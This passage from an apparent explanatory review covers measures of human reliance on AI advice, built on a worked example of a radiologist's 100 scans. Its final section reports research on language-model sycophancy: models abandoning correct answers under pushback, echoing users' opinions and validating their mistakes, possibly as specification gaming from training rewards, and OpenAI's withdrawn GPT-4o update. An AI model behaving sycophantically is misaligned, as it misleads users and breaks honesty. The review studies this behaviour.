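| Only she is right | 12 | Switches to the system's answer in 6 | 6 |
| Only the system is right | 22 | Switches to the system's answer in 11 | 11 |
| Both wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | Switches in 17 | 75 |

She and the system agreed on 66 scans from the start, and she switched to its answer on 17 more, so her final answers match the system's on 83 scans. The agreement fraction is 83%, but about four fifths of that agreement existed before she saw any advice. The switch fraction is 50%, because she switched on 17 of the 34 scans where they initially disagreed.

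These two figures are a poor measure of how well she used the system. A second radiologist with the same first answers might switch in 17 of the 22 cases where the system was right and in none of the 12 where it was wrong. She would also agree with the system on 83 scans and switch in 50% of disagreements, but she would get 87 scans right. A third might switch in only 5 of the 22 cases where the system was right and in all 12 where it was wrong. Her two figures would be the same, but she would get 63 scans right, fewer than she got right alone.

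*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures the two kinds of disagreement separately. When the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects. When the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps. The first radiologist scores 0.5 on both, with a relative AI reliance of 11/22 and a relative self-reliance of 6/12.

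Both values are 0.5, so she switched half the time whether the system was right or wrong. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would have given the same results on average. Her accuracy still rose from 70% to 75%, because the system was right in 22 of the 34 disagreements. An improvement in accuracy is therefore not evidence that she could tell good advice from bad.

| How she treats disagreements | Agreement | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct |
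|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 66% | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Switches half the time | 83% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Always switches | 100% | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Switches only when the system is right | 88% | 1 | 1 | 92 |

Schemmer and colleagues treat a score of 1 on both measures as the ideal. Below that, the two scores are not enough to tell who did better. The radiologist who always switches gets more scans right than the one who switches half the time, but she gives up every correct finding that the system contradicts. Which of them relied on the system more appropriately depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which is a question for decision theory.

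### Three ways to classify the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis sort studies of appropriate reliance into three views. On the traditional view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and refusing right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, covers only cases in which the person and the system disagreed at first and exactly one of them was right. The dominance view, from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), concerns whether the system's influence helps or harms the final decision, and it has a label for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

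| Scans | First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
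| 11 | Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 11 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

(Two more combinations are possible, in which the person abandons an answer that the system shares. The radiologist never does this.)

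On the traditional view, she accepted wrong advice in 14 of the 20 cases where the system was wrong (70%) and rejected right advice in 11 of the 80 cases where it was right (14%). The 70% figure overstates how readily she follows the system, because in 8 of those 14 cases she had already given the same wrong answer herself and kept it after seeing the advice. A researcher who recorded only her final answers could not separate those 8 scans from the 6 on which the system misled her.

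The appropriateness view leaves out those 8 scans, along with the 58 on which both were right. This avoids counting a coincidence as reliance, but a measure restricted to disagreements can also miss actual reliance. For example, the system's agreement might have reassured the radiologist and stopped her from taking the second look that would have revealed her mistake.

The dominance view includes all 100 scans, but its labels can be confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" means that someone who was wrong followed correct advice, which is not excessive in the ordinary sense.

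"Over-reliance" can refer to several different calculations. Under the traditional definition, the radiologist over-relied on 70% of the wrong advice. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review counts only correct first answers that became incorrect because of the advice and divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives 6/34, or 18%, for the same radiologist. Measuring over-reliance as the complement of relative self-reliance gives 6/12, or 50%. Before comparing over-reliance in two papers, a reader has to check which cases the researchers counted and what they divided by.

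Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty collected a first answer and four showed the advice at once, with some studies doing both. The measures varied widely:

| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
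| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

These counts do not represent research on AI advice as a whole, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Those simpler measures are therefore more common elsewhere. In the 22 studies, researchers looked for over-reliance more often than under-reliance. If they did not measure under-reliance, an intervention that made people ignore good advice could look successful.

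Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly recruited through online work platforms, and seven used a simulated AI system. Novices may have little basis for judging whether advice is right, so their relative self-reliance might be a poor guide to that of an experienced radiologist, who more often starts with the correct answer and has more reason to keep it. Most of the tasks also had a fixed set of answers, one of them correct, whereas a conversation with a chatbot often has no fixed set of answers and no single correct one.

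### Why a single score can mislead

Research on explanations shows why it is useful to report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately. Designers often add explanations to help people notice when a system is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that include example cases, explanations that show which features of a case mattered to the system, and no explanation. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with features alone, but relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. Examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the system whether its advice was right or wrong, though the intervals are wide and the two comparisons use different baselines.

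*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar problem with a combined score. The experiment varied whether participants received a single recommendation or one broken down by type of input, and whether it came with a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 3.8 points with the broken-down one. But participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

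The 100 scans show how such a gain can arise. The radiologist who always switches gets 80 right and the one who switches half the time gets 75, although neither can tell good advice from bad. If a system is right in most disagreements, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy. The same intervention would lower accuracy if the system were usually wrong when it disagreed with them.

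### Measuring influence in four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues want researchers to measure a system's influence, meaning its capacity to change a person's decision or their confidence in that decision. They propose a set of measures and apply them to four studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then gave a final diagnosis. One measure, the influence index, is the agreement between the person and the system after the advice minus the agreement before it, with both figures corrected for chance.

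In the example, agreement rises from 66% to 83%. If "nodule" and "no nodule" are equally common answers, two readers who answered at random would agree half the time. The correction divides the points above chance by the 50 points possible, so 66% becomes 0.32 (16/50) and 83% becomes 0.66 (33/50). The influence index is the difference, about 0.34. It measures how much the system changed her answers, but not whether the changes made them more accurate.

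Two further measures compare how often people follow and reject the same kind of advice. The automation bias ratio is how often people who were right follow wrong advice, divided by how often they reject it. The self-anchoring ratio is how often people who were wrong reject right advice, divided by how often they follow it. Both equal 1 for the radiologist, who follows and rejects each kind of advice equally often. A self-anchoring ratio well above 1 means that people mostly stick to their own mistakes when the system could have corrected them.

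The paper reports more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, although the groups it lists add up to 314. About 12,000 of the decisions came from the endoscopy study.

| | Endoscopy | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| Accuracy of the AI advice | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 81% | 79% | 72% | 71% |
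| Answers changed to match the AI, out of all cases | 7% | 10% | 19% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 1.90 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 6.94 |

Clinicians' final answers agreed with the system at almost the same rate in the X-ray and MRI studies, yet clinicians changed their answers to match it about six times as often in the X-ray study. This is the best evidence in the paper that agreement can hide how much people rely on a system, although the X-ray figures come from only seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each. The MRI index of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures for subgroups of those radiologists, which range from 0.03 to 0.18. Those figures are all low, so reliance was probably still higher in the X-ray study.

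(Campagner and colleagues note that others call the share of answers changed to match the AI a "switch fraction". It divides by all cases, however, and not just by disagreements, so the radiologist in the example would score 17% on it and not 50%.)

The MRI radiologists had by far the highest self-anchoring ratio. Campagner and colleagues conclude that they overlooked correct advice too often, and suggest a campaign to make them more aware of what the technology can do. But these radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the system was right 80% of the time, so it can have been right in only slightly more than half of the disagreements. A radiologist who always followed the system would have made only about one more correct diagnosis in 100 than one who ignored it. To improve by more than that, they would have had to recognise which advice was right, and a campaign that only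 made them more favourable to the system would not teach them how. Their automation bias ratio was also very low, as one would expect of people who rarely switched to the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Participants in the heart-tracing study had more reason to switch, because they were right 56% of the time on their own and the system was right 70% of the time. Novices who saw the system's diagnosis changed their answer in 25% of cases, always to match it, while experts did so in 6%. Most of the novices' changes were improvements. After then seeing an explanation, novices changed their answers in only 5% of cases. This lower figure doesn't show that explanations discourage reliance, because participants had already had one chance to switch, and a cardiologist had deliberately written 40% of the explanations to be wrong or not fully relevant.

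Campagner and colleagues also try to measure reliance when the person and the system agree from the start, using changes in the person's confidence. A case counts as appropriate reliance if both are right and the person becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the person becomes less confident. This addresses the gap in the appropriateness view, but a radiologist who was right and had already chosen the highest confidence rating cannot become more confident, so her case cannot count as appropriate reliance.

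The same choice affects their measure of appropriate influence, which compares appropriate reliance with what chance would produce. The MRI study scored −0.59, which they interpret as reliance much worse than chance. Their model of chance assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall, with no allowance for people who give the same rating twice. Experienced radiologists might well do that on most scans, in which case a negative score could partly reflect steady confidence rather than poor use of advice.

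Campagner and colleagues present the four studies as demonstrations of their method and warn against generalising from them. They report 14 measures and break the results down by expertise, skill, confidence and type of advice. They don't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. They advise researchers to pick the measures and subgroups that suit their question rather than use them all. It would help if researchers chose before seeing the data, because the radiologist with the 100 scans can score 83%, 50% or 17% depending on the measure.

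## When is reliance on an AI system too high or too low?

The radiologist's results on 100 scans can be used to argue that she relies on the AI system too little or too much. She gets 75 right with its help and 70 on her own, but the system alone gets 80. She could have matched it by accepting every reading, so she seems to rely on it too little. But she also accepted 14 of its 20 wrong readings and rejected only 11 of its 80 correct ones, so by that count she seems to rely on it too much.

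*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction in published research. People with AI advice may do better than people without it but worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers who analysed the errors in such studies found that people lost most by accepting wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the traditional view of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision only by whether the advice was right. They propose a definition from statistical decision theory, the study of which choices give the best results on average when the outcome is uncertain.

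### A benchmark for the 100 scans

The reliance level, as Guo and colleagues define it, is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The radiologist's reliance level is 17/34, or 50%, the same as her switch fraction. To judge whether that is too high or too low, the framework compares her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the scan, her first answer and the system's answer, and must choose between the two answers. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right on a scan of that sort, but not which one is right.

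Suppose she and the system disagree on 34 scans, of which 20 are clear and 14 are blurred, and the system does much better on the clear ones.

| Disagreements | Scans | System right | Radiologist right | Best choice | She switches in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 20 | 18 | 2 | Follow the system | 10 |
| Blurred scans | 14 | 4 | 10 | Keep her answer | 7 |

The rational baseline is the best score available to someone who has to follow the same source, either the radiologist or the system, on every scan. Always following the radiologist gives 70 correct answers and always following the system gives 80, so the baseline is 80.

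The rational benchmark is the best average score for someone who can decide scan by scan whether to follow the system. When the system and the radiologist disagree, following the system on the clear scans and the radiologist on the blurred ones gives 18 + 10 correct answers. Adding the 58 scans that both read correctly brings the benchmark to 86. This strategy follows the system in 20 of the 34 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 20/34, or 59%. A person over-relies above that level and under-relies below it. The radiologist, at 50%, relies on the system slightly too little.

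She gets 11 fewer correct answers than the benchmark, and only a small part of that shortfall comes from how often she follows the system. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the system exactly 17 times would do so only on clear scans, where it is right 90% of the time. This decision-maker would average 83.6 correct answers: 15.3 on those 17 scans, 0.3 on the other three clear scans, 10 on the blurred scans and 58 on the scans where both were right.

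reliance loss = 86 − 83.6 = 2.4

discrimination loss = 83.6 − 75 = 8.6

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the payoff lost by following it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 6 here, to compare experiments with different payoffs. The radiologist's losses become 0.4 and 1.43. A total above 1 means the person would have done better by either always following the system or never following it.

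If the radiologist's manager told her to trust the system more and she switched in 20 disagreements instead of 17, still without regard to whether the scan was blurred, she would get about 76 scans right. Her reliance level would be exactly appropriate, but she would still be 10 correct answers short. A colleague who always followed the system would over-rely badly, with a reliance level of 100%, but would get 80 right. The appropriate level is therefore a poor target by itself, which is why Guo and colleagues measure both losses in payoffs. If neither the person's nor the AI's answers contained any information about the cases, every reliance level would give the same payoff, and correcting it would not help.

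Even the ideal decision-maker would accept the system's wrong readings on 2 clear scans and on the 8 scans where the radiologist had made the same mistake. These are 10 of the system's 20 errors, so the simpler method of counting accepted errors would give an over-reliance rate of 50% for someone who could not have chosen better.

### Three published experiments reanalysed

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with different amounts of help from an AI. People did better and accepted the AI's answer more often as the help increased. Guo and colleagues found that the AI in this experiment was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their results in almost every condition. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little by also considering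 the human answers. The experiment was therefore badly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

In that experiment, participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap of important words, but a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was better than they were. But the figure was the same for every review, so it is not obvious how it could have helped anyone decide which reviews to rely on the AI for.

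In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had participants answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, so an explanation that only made people more sceptical would have left most of it in place.

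In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the case, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found a lower reliance loss among participants who answered first, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them recognise good advice. The direction of the difference in reliance loss is less certain than the other results, because an appendix that repeats the analysis with a different method seems to show a lower loss among participants who saw the prediction at once.

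### What the benchmark requires

In the example, a missed nodule and a false alarm are equally bad. Suppose the radiologist reports a nodule on a clear scan, the system reports none, and the system is right in nine such cases out of ten. She would miss one nodule if she followed the system in all ten cases, and raise nine false alarms if she kept her own answer. She should follow the system if the two mistakes are equally harmful, but not if a missed nodule is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. The appropriate level of reliance depends on how harmful each mistake is, so two hospitals that weigh the mistakes differently could disagree about whether the same radiologist relies on the system too much or too little.

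Researchers also need to know the correct answers and to estimate how likely each party is to be right on each type of case. Those estimates are difficult to make when every case is unique, as hotel reviews are. If a researcher treats each scan as a separate type, the imaginary decision-maker in effect knows every answer in advance. The benchmark then rises from 86 to 92, the radiologist's reliance loss from 2.4 to 5, and her discrimination loss from 8.6 to 12. Guo and colleagues use this method for their main results and describe it as an upper bound that overfits the data. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check that the grouping also works on data they set aside. They report that their conclusions still hold.

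The framework also needs the person's own answer to each case, which researchers can only estimate for participants who saw the AI's advice from the start. The imaginary decision-maker must choose either the person's answer or the AI's, which excludes compromises such as the radiologist's 11 mm, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. On a question with four options, a person who looks again after disagreeing with the AI might also find that a third answer is correct, and so could in principle score above the supposed maximum.

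Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the experiment gave participants enough information for a rational person to work out the best decision. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Researchers drew conclusions about people's shortcomings in 39 of them, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

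Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented study in which people decide whether to book flights that may run late. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and that each wrong decision costs them $0.50, but not how common delays are. Those who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, so the researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance. But participants have no way to work out when they should follow the AI. Suppose it is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights run late, its warnings are right 80% of the time. If one flight in ten runs late, 100 flights produce 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so a warning is right only 31% of the time. Following every warning would therefore make sense in the first case but not the second.

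Hullman and colleagues separate the reasons that even a well-informed participant can fall short into four losses. A radiologist might start with a mistaken idea of how often the system is right (prior loss), misread what is on the screen (receiver loss), change her mind too much or too little in response (updating loss), or know the odds and still make the worse choice (optimisation loss). Discrimination loss can include all four, so a hospital that measured a high discrimination loss would still have to find out whether its radiologists needed better information, a better screen or more practice.

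### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Fewer people would call a decision over-reliance if they judged it by what the person could have known. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. On the traditional, outcome-graded view, whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. On the strategy-graded view, a person relies appropriately by accepting advice when the AI is more likely than they are to be right.

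Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome for two reasons. First, the outcome is unknown when the decision is made. A patient who saw the best doctor in the world and was unlucky would be judged wrong to have gone. Second, identical decisions can get different grades. Suppose a loan officer follows an AI's recommendation to approve two identical applications. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the officer is judged to have relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and over-relied in the second.

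People can also score high on outcome-graded reliance and still get poor results. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and on their own are right 80% and 50% of the time. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise rely on themselves, so their reliance is almost perfect by the outcome-graded definition. With the AI's help, Avery gets 82% right and Blake gets 55%.

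The two views disagree most clearly when a system is very accurate. Raees and Papangelis write that people who accept everything an accurate system recommends may perform well but do not rely on it appropriately, because they are merely complying. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They think it is plainly appropriate for the person, if unsure, to follow the AI, even in the rare case when the AI is wrong. Raees and Papangelis want people to show they can recognise bad advice, which matters if the system might get worse. But requiring this of people who have no way to recognise bad advice would only lead them to reject good advice at random.

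Guo and colleagues' definition is a way to calculate strategy-graded reliance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information a person has when they decide. This leaves open which information to count. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the past accuracy of the person and the AI, the details of the case, and the AI's recommendation. For example, someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms might accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones.

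In the example of the 100 scans, whether the colleague who always follows the system over-relies on it depends on what information he is assumed to have. If he knows only that the system is right on 80 scans in 100 and he is right on 70, always following it is his best strategy, so his reliance is appropriate. If he can also see which scans are blurred, he should follow the system in only 20 of the 34 disagreements, so he over-relies. Whether a hospital should criticise him depends on whether he could reasonably have been expected to check for blurring.

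Outcomes still matter when reliance is graded by strategy. A hospital can only learn that the system is right on 90% of the disputed clear scans by finding out what the patients had. But a single missed nodule is weak evidence about the strategy behind it, because even the ideal decision-maker would follow the system on two clear scans where it is wrong.

### When checking costs more than it gains

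The payoffs in the framework by Guo and colleagues depend only on the final answer and the truth, so they leave out the time it takes to read a scan. The radiologist in the experiment read every scan before she saw the advice, but in ordinary work she might have to decide whether to read them at all. She would get 80 correct answers by signing all 100 of the system's readings without looking at the scans, and 86 by reading every scan and making ideal use of both her answer and the system's. Reading would then add an average of 0.06 correct answers per scan, which is worth the effort if a correct answer is worth more than the time it takes her to read about 17 scans. At her present score of 75, she spends time reading and gets five fewer correct answers than if she signed all the system's readings.

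*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models reliance as a choice between quickly accepting the AI's recommendation and solving the task oneself, which takes time or effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to work out when accepting is rational. Let r be the reward for a correct answer, p the penalty for a wrong one, and c the deduction for the effort. P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right.

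expected payoff from accepting = P_AI × r − (1 − P_AI) × p

expected payoff from solving = P_H × r − (1 − P_H) × p − c

Accepting pays at least as well when

P_AI ≥ P_H − c/(r + p)

A rational person may therefore accept the AI's answer even when they know they are more accurate. Suppose a radiologist would be right 90% of the time if she studied a scan for ten minutes, and the system is right 85% of the time. If the difference between a right and a wrong answer is worth £100 to her, studying the scan gains her £5 on average. If ten minutes of her time is worth more than that, she is better off accepting the system's answer. But if the difference is worth £10,000 to the patient, studying the scan would gain the patient £500 on average, so a decision not to check can be rational for the radiologist and still be bad for the patient.

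Holstein and colleagues call such decisions over-reliance, because the person would have been more accurate alone, and attribute them to misaligned incentives. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, would judge them by regret, the payoff a person loses by not making the best choice given the true odds and the effort of checking. Biswas describes a perfectly calibrated user of an AI that is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. If accepting its answers unchecked is the best choice, the user's regret is zero, but an error-based measure that counts a partly right answer as half an error still gives an over-reliance score of 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. A similar argument about monitoring automation is that an operator can miss a signal despite checking the displays as often as they should.

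There is evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more. These results are evidence against the idea that over-reliance is an unavoidable mental habit. They don't show that people checked the right amount, because the researchers judged reliance by whether the accepted answers were correct and did not calculate when accepting was the better choice.

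Fok and Weld think the effort of checking an AI's answer is also why explanations so often fail. A path drawn through a maze lets a person quickly confirm that the exit is reachable, but a list of the factors that influenced a prediction of reoffending doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Of the 29 experimental tasks with AI explanations that they list, only five had explanations that let people verify the AI's answer. Those were also the only five in which they credit explanations with making people and AI together perform better than either alone.

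Paying people to solve tasks themselves is another way to change how much they rely on AI. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the image themselves. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. The others earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. The fixed bonus was 3p on every image, and the targeted bonus was 6p only on images where the AI had low confidence.

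| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on which people accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced recorded reliance, but actual reliance fell by less. Participants with the fixed bonus often chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer, at a rate of 45.4%, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these matches were probably honest agreement, but several participants said they did this for the money. The targeted bonus worked better, with a gain of about seven points on the images where human judgement was most useful, but it also made participants less willing to accept the AI's answer where the AI was better than they were.

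Whether the targeted bonus was an improvement depends on what a correct answer and a minute of work are worth. Participants who received it were slightly more accurate but slower. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives 15.4 correct answers per person with the bonus and 16.3 without one, though these are rough estimates because the accuracy figures are weighted averages. An employer who wanted as many correct classifications as possible in five minutes might reasonably have preferred the group without a bonus, which relied on the AI more.

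## What do AI researchers mean by sycophancy, and how do they measure it?

The measures in the previous sections assume that an AI system's advice does not depend on what the person already thinks. That is true of a system that reads scans, but not always of a chatbot. Suppose the radiologist with the 100 scans tells a chatbot her finding each time and asks whether it agrees, and it always says yes. Her final answers match the chatbot's on all 100 scans, but she still gets only 70 right. Researchers cannot calculate her switch fraction, because she and the chatbot never disagree. The 22 scans on which an independent system could have corrected her now look like cases in which both were wrong.

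Most AI researchers would accept that sycophancy means more agreement or flattery than the situation warrants. But their tests measure different things, and the same change to a model can raise its score on one test and lower it on another.

### How approval came to look like the cause

Perez and colleagues (2022) drew attention to sycophancy in language models in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their test, a fictional user gives a short biography and an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose between two answers. Larger models chose the user's preferred answer more often, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes sycophancy as a behaviour that can worsen with scale.

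An answer that matches the user's opinion in this test is only agreement, in the sense used earlier for people. If users' opinions were evenly split between the two options, a model that ignored them would still match half of them. To find out whether the opinion affected the answer, a researcher has to ask the same question as users with opposite views and see whether the answer changes.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from multiple choice to free text. They tested whether five chatbots matched the user's views, gave in to the user on factual matters, repeated the user's mistakes, or gave more positive feedback on work the user liked. Their best-known finding is that people in the training data often preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

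That finding suggests how training could produce sycophancy. In preference training, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses get high predicted scores. The people comparing responses often can't check the facts, and they may pick responses that confirm a user's mistake slightly more often than responses that correct it. If so, the second model gives confirmation a higher score, and the chatbot may end up confirming mistakes much more often than people picked those responses. Some researchers therefore class sycophancy as specification gaming, in which training rewards behaviour that the developers did not intend.

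In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The incident fits well with the explanation that preference training encourages sycophancy, although OpenAI had changed several things at once.

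### Testing each stage of training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then train it on example prompts with suitable responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Preference training comes after both stages, so if it is the main cause of sycophancy, a model should be much less sycophantic before it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had released a copy from every training stage. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with the user's stated opinion, and how often it validates users or accepts their assumptions when giving personal advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

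| Test | Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| | OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
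| Validates the user | SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| | OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| | Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Instruction tuning made a much larger difference, raising the validation scores by 27 to 35 points. It also made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer. The same stage of training therefore increased one kind of sycophancy and reduced another, which is a good reason to doubt that the three tests measure a single trait. (Comparisons with the base models are rough, because a base model often fails to respond as a chatbot would.)

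One of the larger increases came after preference training, during a final stage that rewarded OLMo 3 for answers a computer could check. The model agreed with the user's opinion in 82% of cases before this stage and 94% after it. The rewards did not depend on human approval, so the theory that people's preferences cause sycophancy does not predict this increase.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets with the highest scores came from instruction tuning. They note that this suggests, but does not prove, that those datasets caused the behaviour. They derived the pattern from the opinion test, so it may be a poor measure of the other kinds of sycophancy.

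The results weaken the claim that sycophancy begins with preference training. Later papers made that claim sound more certain than it was, since Perez and colleagues had already found similar levels of sycophancy in models without preference training. But the three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a company that trains a much larger model on its own users' ratings might well get a different result, as OpenAI's account suggests. People's preferences could also influence a model earlier, during instruction tuning, if the responses used for it came from people or chatbots that already tended to agree.

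### Five ways to measure sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found five main approaches. Each has at least one other explanation for a high score. (The last three examples in the table are illustrations.)

| Approach | Example | Other explanation for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | "I am a 38-year-old PhD candidate", followed by an opinion and a question | The model is adapting its answer to the user's background |
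| Direct questioning | "Are you sure about that?" after a correct answer | The model's answers are unstable in general |
| Misleading keywords | "Which Norwegian chemist discovered penicillin?" | Any misleading wording confuses the model |
| Misleading text about an image | A photograph of a red bus with the question "Why is this bus green?" | The model has misread the image |
| Scoring by another language model | "Did the assistant agree more than it should have?", asked about a finished conversation | The judging model has biases of its own |

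The first four methods provoke sycophancy and the fifth scores it, so researchers often combine them. For example, Yang and colleagues used persona prompts, then used another model to classify whether each response matched the user's opinion.

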